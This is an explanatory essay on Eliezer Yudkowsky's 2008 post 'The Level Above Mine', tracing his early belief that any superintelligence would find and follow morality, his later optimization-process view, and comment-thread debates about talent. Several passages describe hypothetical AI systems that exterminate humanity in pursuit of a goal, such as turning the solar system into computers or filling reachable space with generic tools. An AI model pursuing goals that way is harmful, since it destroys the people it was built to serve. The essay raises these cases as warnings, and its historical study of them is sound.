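# Yudkowsky's "The Level Above Mine" and his limits as a Friendly AI researcher

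## The post, its author and the mistakes behind it

"The Level Above Mine" is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 26 September 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the systematic mistakes human minds make. Yudkowsky had just turned 29. He was self-taught, had no university degree, and worked on artificial intelligence (AI) at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit he had co-founded in 2000. He and the economist Robin Hanson were the blog's main authors. nameandnature (2008), a reader going through the archive that October, described it to friends as the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Yudkowsky as "an interesting character". GreaterWrong, a website that mirrors his posts, lists thirty for September 2008, an average of one a day, though six are only collections of quotations.

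His subject was Friendly AI, his term both for an artificial intelligence designed to have goals that are good for humanity and for the project of learning to build one. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined it by outward behaviour, saying that an AI able to make real-world plans should act in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. The definition covers machines far more capable than humans, so he ruled out any safeguard that works only while the machine has limited intelligence or believes something false.

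In *The Level Above Mine*, Yudkowsky writes that he wants to master AI as the physicist E. T. Jaynes had mastered probability theory, but that he has not yet mastered any subject that well. Until he does, he must accept that he might never do so, either because he lacks the innate talent (a friend had named the mathematician John Conway as cleverer than him) or because he spent too much of his youth on things other than mathematics. He gives himself credit for admitting this only because he has acted on it, by writing partly for a younger mind that might learn from his successes and errors and then surpass him.

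The post belongs to the Coming of Age sequence, in which Yudkowsky recounts his early errors about AI and how he abandoned them. The essay before it, "My Naturalistic Awakening", describes how he recognized the largest of those errors. In the book version, the next essay is "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", which leads up to his decision in late 2002 to stop. On the blog in 2008, two other essays on ability came between them, "Competent Elites" and "Above-Average AI Scientists". Bensinger keeps the blog order in *Original Sequences*, where "The Level Above Mine" is ninth of fourteen.

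In early 2009 Yudkowsky used his daily blog essays to start LessWrong, a community site that Bloom (2019), in *A brief history of LessWrong*, describes as growing out of them. An ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, followed in 2015. It leaves out the two essays on ability and makes small changes of wording elsewhere. For example, in the book the Yudkowsky of 2001 is impatient for "MIRI" to start coding, although the Singularity Institute did not become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) until 2013.

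In 2012 volunteers reposted Yudkowsky's essays day by day, and *[SEQ RERUN] The Level Above Mine* summarised this one as saying that some people have mastered their fields more fully than he has mastered his. The *Rationality Reading Group* of 2016, where it appears as essay 300 of the book, used the same summary. The summary is fair to the opening but leaves out the talent and the humility, which are most of what people have argued about since. Readers were still meeting in Berkeley over the essays in 2025, when *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group #32* (Baker, Aella and colleagues, 2025) announced another Tuesday session.

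### The argument of 1997

Before the admission in this post, Yudkowsky had once been very sure of himself. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was 17. By "Singularity" he meant the moment when minds smarter than human ones come into being and begin to improve themselves. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he describes his plan between 1996 and 2000 as getting a superintelligence of any kind as fast as possible, through hand-made rules of thumb, evolving programs, open-source collaboration or, preferably, all of them at once.

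Safety did not come into the plan, because he believed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it. By 1997 he had an argument for this, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. It begins with a confession of ignorance: nobody knows whether life has a meaning. Suppose it has one with probability *p*. The expected value of an action is then

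*p* × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0,

since in a meaningless world every outcome is worth the same, namely nothing. The second term is equal for all actions and drops out of any comparison between them. So one should always act as if life had a meaning. People have failed for millennia to find out what that meaning is, which suggests that the problem is too hard for them, and the right course is to build a superintelligence that can solve it.

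The argument also addressed the fear that such a machine would kill everybody. On this reasoning, either killing everybody is right, so there is nothing to complain about, or nothing is right or wrong, so the critic has no grounds for calling the project wrong.

Yudkowsky later said that he could not count the flaws. The most important is his unstated assumption that an argument able to move any mind is the same thing as what people mean by "right". Without this assumption, there is a third possibility, which the reply to the critic leaves out. Killing everybody can be wrong in the ordinary human sense, and the machine can understand this perfectly well but have no motive to care. He also noticed that the zero in the sum was arbitrary, since the values would also cancel in a meaningless world where everything was worth 100. He took this as a sign that he had pictured value as a substance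 contained in outcomes, whereas in decision theory a utility function only records preferences between them.

A message from the period shows that the 2008 account does not exaggerate the old belief. Yudkowsky (1998) was arguing on a mailing list with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He had written that if something is objectively the moral thing to do, the minds that come after the Singularity will follow the same reasoning, and that if morality does not bind them, "we have a REAL problem". Bostrom replied that he was not at all certain that superintelligence implies morality, since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. Yudkowsky therefore faced the central objection in December 1998, and he had himself said what would follow if it were true.

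He says it did not move him because he was good at refuting other people but never turned that skill on himself. He had a clever excuse for leaving "intelligence" and "morality" undefined, since earlier thinkers had proposed definitions that missed the point. He also tied morality to consciousness and to the question of why anything exists, and guessed that all three needed new physics that human brains could use but not understand. That gave him one more reason to leave the matter to a superintelligence. The sequence starts the story in his childhood, when people rewarded him for believing that intelligence counts for more than experience or wisdom.

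### A retreat in small steps

The change began in 2000 with what looked to him like a minor gap in his reasoning. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he recalls thinking that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. Under his theory, he could answer that in a meaningless world there is nothing especially right about respecting anyone's preferences. But people with that preference would still have a reason to oppose his project and support another one, and he had prided himself on a plan that gave nobody a reason to fight. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, would presumably also rather not die, whatever the meaning of life turned out to be, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money on false terms.

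The thought weakens the 1997 argument more than he saw at the time. The meaningless case cancels out only if all outcomes in it are equal, and they are not equal for people who want to stay alive.

He dealt with the gap in his reasoning by asking, as a fallback, how one would write a morality into a machine if superintelligences turned out not to draw their motives from pure logic. He now thinks his reasons for asking were poor, but that this didn't matter because the question made him work on the problem in technical detail for the first time, and he improved with practice.

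It is unclear how far the institute shared this concern at its founding. MIRI writes in its own history that its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that it turned to safety between 2000 and 2003. But Timelines quotes a mission from the institute's tax forms, "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and dates it to the founding in July 2000. Nonprofits file those forms after the year they cover, so the institute may have adopted the word "Friendly" shortly after its founding.

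The new work resulted in *Creating Friendly AI*, which was published on 15 June 2001 and is about 280 pages long. In 2008 Yudkowsky recalled that he had seen Friendly AI as a precaution, a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life was meaningless, and that he had not thought he knew whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

The 2001 document only partly fits this memory. Its opening pages state that the future of humanity is at stake and that failure could do unlimited harm. They describe a machine that, when asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, converts the solar system into computing equipment and exterminates humanity in the process. The two accounts do not flatly contradict each other, because people can take precautions against an enormous loss too. But a reader of the 2001 text alone would think its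 author more worried than the younger self Yudkowsky described seven years later. Perhaps he wrote about the danger as something designers should guard against before he believed that his own earlier design was an example of it.

His strategy barely changed. He gave up the idea of an open-source crash programme but still wanted to share all information and to begin programming once the money arrived. In July 2001 the institute formally began developing Flare, a programming language meant to help build a superhuman AI, and cancelled it in 2003. Meanwhile he allowed a 10 and then a 20 per cent chance that he had been mistaken, but he never said outright, "I was wrong before," and he found new justifications for much the same plan.

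Yudkowsky faults himself for not rethinking his plans as his estimate changed. Moving from 10 to 20 per cent is no fault in itself, especially on his later view that probabilities are degrees of belief to be revised on evidence. But each shift was small enough for him to repair the argument and carry on, so it never seemed natural to ask whether his whole strategy, built on the assumption that AI could not be dangerous, still made sense. He thinks he should have stopped completely in 2001 and rethought everything that rested on that assumption.

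### The optimization process

In 2002 Yudkowsky still was not sure that the 1997 plan would have failed. That April he circulated a draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a long paper on how human intelligence works and how it evolved, which he then thought was about AI. Emil Gilliam, a reader, remarked that Yudkowsky's picture of AI looked much like his picture of the human mind. Yudkowsky answered that a completely alien design would be too hard for human engineers to understand while building it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he calls this answer an excuse, like that of someone who does not understand flight and concludes that a flying machine must have feathers.

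The paper gave him two examples of things that produce complicated, well-fitted results. The two were natural selection, which blindly tries things out in the world, and human intelligence, which uses foresight to try them out in imagination. With only two cases, he saw a contrast and kept thinking in terms of it.

The third case came from a science fiction story he never finished, about a physical effect that worked across time to force a particular outcome. If A leads to B and B leads to C, then forcing C to happen means A and B have to happen first. The effect had no mind and no ancestors, yet it arranged events as though someone had planned them. Because the three cases were so different, he looked for what they shared. He called it an optimization process, meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

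AI researchers had long defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Yudkowsky thought the new phrase was more than a restatement of this, because the word "goal" suggests somebody who wants something. One can easily imagine such a being growing wiser, judging its own goals and dropping the bad ones, or realising that its programmers had meant something else. People aren't tempted to imagine this of the device in the story, which just produces C.

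He then looked at an AI in the same way. It takes in information through its senses and sends instructions to its motors. In between, a model predicts which outcomes each action would lead to, a utility function scores those outcomes, and the machine takes the action with the best expected score. A better model makes the machine more effective at reaching high-scoring outcomes, but it doesn't supply or correct the scores, which come from whatever utility function the builders put in. The 1997 argument had relied on intelligence to find the right goals, and no step in this process does that.

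Yudkowsky writes that his old goal system, so far as the design was coherent enough to discuss at all, would have wiped out the human species for no purpose. It would then have filled every region the machine could ever reach with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. He does not explain why it would make tools in particular, but a possible reason follows from the 1997 argument. A machine that has yet to learn its true purpose should gather whatever is useful for almost any purpose. If it never learns that purpose, it keeps gathering, and the material it could use includes human bodies.

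The concept of an optimization process shows that great power to steer events need not come with any tendency to steer them well. That is enough to refute the 1997 argument, though it does not prove that every superintelligence would be dangerous. Bostrom had cast doubt on the argument about four years earlier just by pointing out that clever villains exist. The new concept gave Yudkowsky a mechanism he could follow from start to finish, and after that he could no longer tell himself that the old plan might have gone right.

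Yudkowsky himself warns that his neat account may be unreliable. He remembers the important events but is not sure of their order, let alone their years; people who were there had already corrected him once, and he could hardly bear to reread his old writing. When a commenter on Overcoming Bias mentioned his old claim that a logical paradox would drive an AI mad, he replied that he would be shocked to learn he had ever made it, and got back a list of section titles from his own 1998 design document. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the whole episode to roughly 2000 to 2003, with the last realization in 2003, but it is a guide to his posts and so does not independently confirm them. There is better evidence for the errors than for the dates. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, based on a reading of the old papers and mailing lists, reports an early record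 worse than its author had expected.

In the same comment thread, Yudkowsky linked the awakening to the post that followed it. He wrote that, if he had the timeline right, he grasped the level Jaynes had reached only after learning to think of intelligence as a natural process, and that reaching such a view had been his whole ambition until then.

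## Levels of ability, and the talent a field demands

Yudkowsky compares himself with two men in the post, and both times he asks someone else to judge. He had lent his copy of Jaynes's *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* to Xiaoguang "Mike" Li, who told him that Jaynes was like a thousand-year-old vampire. Li meant this as praise, since vampires in fantasy fiction grow stronger with age. Yudkowsky asked whether Li got the same sense from him. Li shook his head, apologised and began to explain what was special about Jaynes, and Yudkowsky said he already knew. In the version on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky adds that he had never thought he was on Jaynes's level and only wondered how he came across.

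The comparison was not quite fair, because Li knew Yudkowsky in person and Jaynes from a carefully finished book, which, Yudkowsky concedes, lets an author show only the best side. A commenter on the post said that Jaynes had made at least one notable blunder in Bayesian probability theory, which he could have avoided by following his own rules. But the gap that troubled Yudkowsky does not depend on Li's impression. Yudkowsky could so far only argue forcefully about his subject, and had not worked out its equations as Jaynes had done for his.

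The other comparison came from Marcello Herreshoff, who had worked with Yudkowsky. When Yudkowsky asked whether he knew anyone who seemed substantially more intelligent by nature, Herreshoff thought for a moment and named John Conway, whom he had met at a summer mathematics camp. Conway had struck him as having "a tremendous amount of mental horsepower", and Herreshoff started to describe a problem they had worked on together.

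Yudkowsky considers three explanations. The first is that Herreshoff had seen Conway work on mathematics that Conway had thoroughly mastered, but had never seen Yudkowsky work on a subject that Yudkowsky knew equally well. The second is that Conway's brain might suit mathematics and Yudkowsky's might suit AI, so neither would do well in the other's field. The third is that Yudkowsky might be "strictly dumber", meaning that Conway was better along every dimension. Yudkowsky admits that this possibility hurts his ego.

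Li was judging expertise, which a person gains by study, whereas Yudkowsky had asked Herreshoff about native talent, the ability a person starts with. A person can have a great deal of one and little of the other. A later reader guessed that Jaynes had thought for very long hours, and by the time he wrote the book had done as much mathematics as a hobbyist would in thousands of years. If so, Jaynes's strength came from practice, and Li's comparison of him to a vampire is no evidence about his talent. Yudkowsky also writes that ranking Jaynes's expertise above his own does not necessarily mean placing himself beneath Jaynes as a person.

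His reasoning about talent is scattered over several paragraphs. Put in order, it runs:

1. People cannot tell apart levels of ability that lie far above their own.
2. Yudkowsky has not mastered AI as Jaynes mastered probability theory.
3. So his native talent may be too small for him ever to do so.
4. Below some level of talent, a person cannot do the important work in this field.

Nobody in the thread disputed that he had yet to match Jaynes. The arguments were about the other steps.

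### How far up people can see

Yudkowsky suggests, as what he calls a wild guess, that everything more than about one standard deviation above a person (15 points on most IQ scales) may start to blur together. His evidence is an anecdote in which someone earnestly told him that he was really bright and ought to go to college. The remark was kind but showed that the speaker could not place his ability very exactly.

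By Yudkowsky's own rule, the most he could learn from Herreshoff's answer was that Conway was ahead of him by some unknown amount. Suppose an observer ranks people correctly up to one standard deviation above himself, and everyone higher looks the same to him. If Yudkowsky and Conway are both above that limit, Herreshoff's choice of Conway is no evidence that Conway is abler. If only Conway is above it, Herreshoff has ranked them correctly but cannot know how far apart they are.

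Herreshoff raised this problem himself in the comments. Mathematics was his strongest subject, so if the guess was literally true, he could recognize higher levels of ability in mathematics than in any other field, including philosophy. He agreed that Yudkowsky was unlikely to catch up with Conway in mathematics but denied that Yudkowsky was strictly dumber, because Yudkowsky was "head and shoulders above Conway" in philosophical intuition.

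If we trust this reply, it rules out the worst of the three explanations. But Herreshoff had just said that he sees less far in philosophy than in mathematics, so his reassurance is less reliable than his original answer. He also could not say how much of Yudkowsky's insight came from native intelligence and how much from starting out with good ideas, and added that he could ask the same about Conway.

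The other commenters' estimates varied widely. One called Yudkowsky "inhumanly genius". Another, who knew the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, called him the brightest person they knew. A mathematician who had worked on a project with Conway found Yudkowsky's ideas more prescient than Conway's, and also said they knew people far above Conway's level. Another commenter put him at about their own level, give or take a couple of standard deviations. Jef Allbright, who had followed Yudkowsky since 1996 and managed teams of scientists for over twenty years, placed him near the top but not at it, and said his sheltered arrogance had always stood out.

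Some readers were annoyed. One wrote that Yudkowsky sometimes made them ill because he ignored the circumstances that had helped successful people succeed. Another thought the blog was youthful, with youthful worries. Yudkowsky told his admirers that, unfortunately for his peace of mind, he heard "You're the brightest person I know" less often from people who also knew Conway.

One would expect such a spread if people cannot rank those above them, but also if there is no single scale to rank them on. The thread does not contain enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

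One reader offered sport as a counterexample, since people who are hopeless at it can still tell a good school player from an international one. Someone replied that we use our judgment to judge athletes, but have nothing further with which to judge our judgment. That is too strong, since we can also check judgment against results, such as whether a proof holds up or a forecast comes true. Sport has public scores, so spectators can judge players without sharing their skill. By contrast, a musician in the thread said that listeners who saw him play five or ten instruments took him for a genius, while other musicians recognised him as an amateur with money for interesting instruments. The rule therefore seems to hold best where only practitioners can judge a performance. Friendly AI in 2008 was an extreme case, with hardly any practitioners and no results to judge them by.

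None of this removes the worry about Yudkowsky's talent, because he claims only that he might never reach Jaynes's level, and that possibility doesn't depend on testimony. Herreshoff's answer was supposed to make it seem more likely, but the blurring rule somewhat weakens his answer as evidence.

### The ante

Yudkowsky ends the post by rejecting the common consolation that someone less brilliant than Jaynes or Conway can still do important things in their chosen field. He writes that he knows this is not how it works, but he doesn't say why.

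A commenter called Kragen said the rejected view sounded much like that of Richard Hamming, a Bell Labs mathematician whose well-known talk "You and Your Research" is about how scientists come to do important work. Kragen asked what Yudkowsky believed instead. Yudkowsky replied that it is easy to talk about the importance of effort if you happen to be Hamming. Poker players who can afford the ante at a high-stakes table, which they pay before receiving any cards, can likewise say that the ante counts for little and that playing the cards well is what matters, but this advice doesn't help someone who can't afford to sit down.

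This is a good point about Hamming's evidence. If a laboratory selects strictly for talent, the remaining differences between its members will come largely from effort, courage and choice of problem, and an observer there will underrate the importance of talent. But this doesn't establish how much talent Friendly AI research requires. Nobody had yet done that work, so there were no examples to judge from.

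One commenter estimated how much talent technical fields require, based on acquaintances who had passed contests and difficult examinations. By this estimate, a person needs to be about 1 in 100 to become a competent specialist and about 1 in 300 to understand any technical field deeply with reasonable effort. Someone at the 1 in 10,000 level might reach a given skill three times as fast as someone at 1 in 1,000. These are personal estimates, but they imply a different view from Yudkowsky's, in which people above a fairly modest threshold differ mainly in how fast they learn, and slower people can compensate by spending more years.

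Others objected that science does not depend on people like Jaynes. One wrote that humanity would never have got anywhere if only such people made progress, since there are too few of them and most advances are incremental. Another appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that a person can be useful while being worse than someone else at everything. A brilliant scientist's secretary frees the scientist's time for work that only the scientist can do. Both objections are right about most fields, and the second shows that even the "strictly dumber" man can do useful work. But Yudkowsky was asking whether he could solve the central problem himself, and a field can have plenty of useful jobs and still contain a problem none of its members can solve.

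The shortest objection in the thread may be the best. A commenter told Yudkowsky that uncertainty about his abilities was tiny beside uncertainty about the difficulty of the problem. Imagine both on one scale, so that he succeeds if his ability exceeds the difficulty. Say the standard deviation of his estimate is 0.5 for ability and 2 for difficulty (the figures are invented). If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the margin between them is

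√(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.06.

It would fall only to 2 if Yudkowsky learned his own ability exactly. He could have learned almost nothing about his chances by asking Herreshoff about Conway, whatever the answer.

Ben Goertzel, a researcher who was trying to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine able to reason and act across most subjects, as people can), thought that general intelligence was one ingredient among several, along with specialized intelligence, a wise choice of problems and personality traits such as persistence. Another commenter added being in the right place at the right time and 10 to 30 years of development. Michael Vassar, who later became president of the Singularity Institute, made the point more exactly. He said that perhaps a dozen factors contribute to intellectual work, and that many people come out best under some weighting of those factors, which they are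 then tempted to call "real intelligence". He described such people as lying on an efficient frontier of aptitude. He would have picked Steve Jobs at 25 over the mathematician Terence Tao at 25 for his own team to save the world, though he would have liked both.

If Yudkowsky is strictly dumber than Conway, he is off this frontier, because no set of positive weights can put him ahead of someone who is better on every factor. If the twelve factors were independent, the chance that one randomly chosen person beats another on all of them would be (1/2)¹², or 1 in 4,096. Real abilities tend to go together, and Conway was not chosen at random, so the true chance was higher, but Yudkowsky had little reason to think it likely. Being on the frontier still does not qualify someone for Friendly AI research. Vassar noted that points on the frontier are not all equally important to the mission, and someone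 can be the best in the world at a mixture of skills that the problem does not require.

### Whether talent stops mattering

A commenter who supported Goertzel cited a book by the sceptic Michael Shermer, which reports studies finding that creativity and intelligence are statistically unrelated at high levels of intelligence. Another replied that this was only roughly true, and linked to a 2006 paper from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. This project, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, finds unusually able children by giving them the SAT, a test meant for college applicants several years older, and follows them into adult life. An ordinary school test wouldn't work because nearly all these children would get close to full marks.

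According to the commenter, the paper showed that children at the 99.99th percentile in mathematics at age 12 (1 in 10,000) had a significant further advantage over those at the 99.8th (1 in 500). On a bell curve the two groups are only about 0.8 standard deviations apart, less than the distance at which Yudkowsky guessed that people start to look alike.

The finding counts against the idea that extra ability makes no difference once a person is bright enough. It does not show that there is an ante, or minimum level of talent, because the advantage seems to grow gradually with ability rather than jump at a threshold. It also can't isolate native talent, because a 12-year-old's score already reflects some years of teaching and interest. Such a study can count outcomes like doctorates and patents, but these are much more common than founding a new science. Hsu (2016) quotes the psychologist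 Zach Hambrick, who calls the project's work "an essential piece" of the puzzle of how to maximize people's potential but says that all the other pieces are needed too.

The claim about creativity also provoked a stronger reaction. One commenter replied "I defy the data", arguing that nobody could look at the mathematician John von Neumann and say that genius doesn't help. The commenter gave the physicist Richard Feynman's measured IQ as 137 and took this as a fault in IQ tests. Others corrected the figure to the 120s, which makes the tests look even worse at the top of the range.

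### Competent elites

Over the next two days Yudkowsky extended his idea of levels from mathematics to business and science. In "Competent Elites", he recalls growing up believing that executives rise by charm and flattery, and then meeting some. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson shocked him after a talk in which the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler argued that defences against rogue nanomachines could work like immune systems. Yudkowsky was queuing to point out flaws in the analogy when Jurvetson, ahead of him, did it better. Jurvetson explained that natural viruses face a trade-off between deadliness and spread, and that closer connections between people had led to larger pandemics.

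At a private gathering where about half the guests were chief executives, Yudkowsky met people who understood hard topics faster than most, made fewer mistakes and even seemed happier and more alive. In his rough ranking, ordinary researchers at an AI conference were near the bottom, partners at lesser venture capital firms and the few members of Congress he had met were above them, and Jurvetson was higher still.

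Yudkowsky thinks that being an executive also requires a minimum level of talent. He guesses that an executive is someone who can function without anybody above them to take over or correct mistakes, and that most people given such a job would "melt and catch fire". He repeatedly warns that his sample is biased, since he had met only the kind of executive who attends events he is invited to.

The larger problem is that Yudkowsky judged ability by his impressions of people. He writes that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had a visible aura of competence, although he thought Brooks's approach to AI was dreadful and could not remember any striking idea from his talk. One commenter observed that chief executives get their jobs partly by seeming smart. Another told him to look at whether such people were more productive, not at how impressive they seemed. The next day Yudkowsky credited Hanson with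 the related point that if people with big reputations seem more intelligent to him, he may just be using the same cues as those who gave them the reputations. In that case, his impression is not an independent check.

Yudkowsky had supplied an example himself when he noted that the men at the gathering were noticeably taller than average. Height correlates with intelligence, but gwern, another commenter, put the correlation at only 0.2. At that level, height accounts for just 4 per cent of the variation in intelligence, so something besides intelligence had probably helped the tall men succeed.

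Yudkowsky did have some better evidence, which could be checked and did not depend on anyone's aura. In the comments on *Above-Average AI Scientists*, he recalled that Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had gently corrected his misunderstanding of Gödel's theorem long after Yudkowsky thought he was finished with the theorem.

### The chemist who wanted to help

*Above-Average AI Scientists* opens with Yudkowsky struggling to explain to a pleasant man, eager to start work on Friendly AI, that he didn't have a hope. The man replied that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would have trouble finding anybody. Yudkowsky sees this as an example of the blurring rule, since the applicant knew he was cleverer than most people but could not see how much room was left above him. He adds that even the best person in the world has levels above them that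 nobody has reached. The best physicist in ancient Greece, for example, probably could not have imagined Newton.

The anecdote illustrates a threshold of talent but doesn't prove that one exists. A high threshold would explain why the chemist was judged to have no hope, but so would a mistaken judgment of the chemist's ability. The chemist's remark has some force as a point about numbers, because the more talent a project demands, the fewer people it can recruit.

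At an early AGI conference, Yudkowsky had lunch with the head of a corporate AGI project, who had better credentials than he did, earned at least three times as much, and turned out to be a creationist. That convinced him that nobody has to pass a test before starting such a project. He judged the typical attendee to be one level above the typical mainstream AI researcher and clearly below leading figures such as John McCarthy and Peter Norvig. He attributes this to selection, because the best researchers know how hard AGI is and work on something else, which leaves it to people who don't. As a young man he had compared himself with these people and become "way too impressed" with himself as a result.

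James Miller, an economist, answered that most of the benefits of innovation come from gradual improvements, for which fifty people just bright enough to get a master's degree in chemistry would be worth far more than one person with Yudkowsky's IQ. He expected AGI to come from small, continuous improvements to services such as Google search. Carl Shulman replied that a fiftyfold difference between the weakest and strongest mathematicians or programmers would not be surprising when the task is to invent new techniques. He said that tenfold gaps already exist in ordinary software work, and that companies hide them by giving people tasks that suit them.

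Shulman also said that four geniuses with 200 passable assistants may do better than six geniuses alone, but that it doesn't follow that 2,000 passable programmers would do better than the four geniuses and their assistants. Miller replied that the passable programmers contribute in both cases, so the chemist could help if he learned to program. Miller proposed salaries as a test and asked whether Google would pay Yudkowsky fifty times what it paid its average engineer, but said he did not know whether pure engineers ever earn that much more.

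Miller was right that "not a hope" is too strong for a field with work to delegate. But Yudkowsky complained that the AGI researchers were hurrying to write code before they had a precise enough theory. Until that theory existed, 200 assistants would have had little to do.

In the essay, Yudkowsky held that exceptional talent was needed to build an AI whose behaviour its makers can determine in advance. He thought a crowd of ordinary researchers could not do this by accumulating lucky results. But he feared they might still build AGI by sharing partial successes and piling up tricks, much as natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. They would then have about as much control over the result as evolution had.

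Several commenters doubted that Yudkowsky could tell who might contribute. One mocked the idea that he had "sorting-hat vision" and could tell after chatting with someone for a few minutes that they would never contribute. Yudkowsky answered that he was making gross distinctions, not choosing among twenty nearly equal candidates. He asked whether anyone really believed that a creationist could knowingly design a mind from scratch, and at least one commenter did. Another listed major thinkers with religious views, including Thomas Bayes and the game theorist Robert Aumann, though being religious doesn't mean rejecting evolution.

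Phil, a commenter who knew other people interested in AGI, proposed to rate them by

intelligence × precision ÷ own estimate of precision,

and thought Yudkowsky did well on the first term and badly on the rest. As a formula it has an odd result, since anyone who judges their own precision correctly gets the same score whether they are careful or sloppy. But it adds something that the ladder of levels leaves out, which is the harm that clever people can do when they overrate their own care. Goertzel asked Vassar, who had been using the word freely, what "level" was supposed to mean. He offered three candidates: IQ, demonstrated accomplishment, and the degree of agreement with Vassar's own beliefs.

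## The standard he took from Jaynes, and what it did to the Friendly AI project

Yudkowsky was using Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, before he knew that anyone disputed its use. In his October 2008 essay *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, he recalls someone asking him a garbled version of an old puzzle. You meet a mathematician on the street, and she tells you that she is a mother of two and that at least one child is a boy. How likely is it that she has two boys?

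The usual solution counts cases. The children can be boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy or girl-girl, each with probability 1/4. Her remark rules out girl-girl, and one of the three remaining cases has two boys, so the answer is 1/3. Yudkowsky objected that a mother with one of each could just as well have mentioned the girl. If she mentions the boy half the time, the chance of hearing "at least one is a boy" is

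1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/2.

Families with two boys contribute 1/4 of this, so the probability of two boys is (1/4) ÷ (1/2) = 1/2. In the correct version of the puzzle, you ask the mother whether at least one is a boy and she says yes. The answer is then 1/3, because a mother with a boy and a girl has to say yes.

The other person called 1/2 the Bayesian answer. Orthodox statisticians, he said, just count the cases, since nobody can know how likely she is to say one thing or the other. Yudkowsky replied that counting cases doesn't avoid the guess but sets it at 1. Let *q* be the probability that a mother with one of each mentions the boy. The answer is

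1 ÷ (1 + 2*q*),

which is 1/3 when *q* is 1 and 1/2 when *q* is 1/2. A commenter suggested that she might come from a culture where having a son matters a great deal, which would make *q* larger. Bayes's rule gives exactly one answer for each value of *q*, but it doesn't tell anyone what *q* is.

### From tools to laws

At the time, Yudkowsky thought of the rule as a neat tool. Like most people who hoped to build AGI, he was collecting techniques and algorithms and did not think intelligence had mathematical laws. Jaynes's *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003) changed his mind. Jaynes would solve a problem in several ways to show that every legitimate method gave the same result, then find the illegitimate step behind someone else's different result. Yudkowsky came to see probability theory as a set of laws. People may have to approximate them because exact calculation takes too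 much computation, but they then do worse than they could have. He had made a related point in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, citing a 1996 draft by Jaynes for the claim that the results of Bayesian probability are theorems.

He compared this with the state of Friendly AI. The AGI researchers he argued with each had a plan for making a machine friendly, often invented when he asked, and no two plans agreed. When they said they saw no reason why a plan would fail, they were only reporting their ignorance. He realised that his own plans rested on the same kind of reasoning.

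Some readers thought he overrated the book. One, Larry D'Anna, found its first two chapters full of technical mistakes and hidden assumptions. Cox's theorem derives the rules of probability from conditions on consistent reasoning, but D'Anna knew of no version that came close to making those rules "inviolable on pain of paradox", as Yudkowsky had put it. Another reader noted that Jaynes's method for choosing initial probabilities needs a starting distribution of its own, a "prior prior". This is the problem of *q* again, since the laws lead from assumptions to conclusions but someone has to supply the assumptions. The gap is small in the puzzle, but in Friendly AI the missing assumptions include what counts as good for humanity, which is a large part of the problem.

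Phil, the commenter who had proposed the formula for rating AGI researchers, objected on practical grounds. That morning he had given a talk on predicting the functions of newly sequenced genes, using a method that ignores a possible correlation because the exact calculation was too difficult. He wrote that it is better to have an answer you can compute than an optimal one you can't. Earlier in the thread, another commenter had argued that knowing the ideal helps people find good approximations, much as understanding a theoretically perfect heat engine helps them build locomotives. Yudkowsky's own example was a book on probabilistic reasoning by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Reading it, he realized that without the underlying theory he could have wasted a career on special-purpose logics.

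### "I'm not ready"

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates his change of course to late 2002, when he saw what his 1997 design would have done. He does not remember whether he had read Jaynes's book by then, so it may have helped cause the change or only shaped what he did afterwards.

Yudkowsky once persuaded another would-be AGI builder to take Friendly AI seriously, and the man lamented having almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought it would be vain to say the same of himself. He also refused to take comfort in having had no code to run, because he had fully intended to write and run it.

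Instead he told himself that he was not ready to write code and did not yet know how to build an AGI. He says that an AGI researcher who admits this loses a great deal of status. Colleagues respect people who have a program, or who promise one once they have funding, and they understand those who have given up on AGI for narrower work. They have no category for someone who intends to build AGI and is still finding out how. Goertzel answered that this is just theoretical AI research, which makes up a fair share of academic work in the field. Yudkowsky replied that the academics doing it no longer expected to code an AGI at the end.

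He threw out all his old theories and took up probability theory and decision theory, hoping to extend them to reflectivity, a system's ability to reason about and change itself. His new rule came from Ursula Le Guin's novel *The Farthest Shore*, in which a character advises doing only what you must do and "cannot do in any other way". For AI, this meant accepting a design only if he understood the problem deeply enough to see that no other design would work.

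Taken literally, this standard requires more than Jaynes did. Jaynes reached the same answer by several methods, so only the answer was unique. Two quite different designs might likewise both be safe. A more reasonable reading is that a designer should be able to explain why each part has to satisfy the conditions it does.

Phil asked for ten or twenty scientists who had succeeded by following such a rule. He guessed that, outside mathematics, following it had led to less than 5 per cent as many important discoveries as breaking it had. Someone replied that scientists in most fields can wait for lucky accidents because their mistakes are survivable. The disagreement therefore depends on whether people would survive the first serious mistake with a powerful AI.

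### Not graded on a curve

Yudkowsky used to argue that he had allowed for the risk of a basic error and that going ahead was still the best choice. In late 2002 he concluded that the risk had never felt real to him. He wrote that "Nature was still allowed to kill you" even if you obeyed the rules of science, had the best project of all the candidates and gave excellent reasons for every step.

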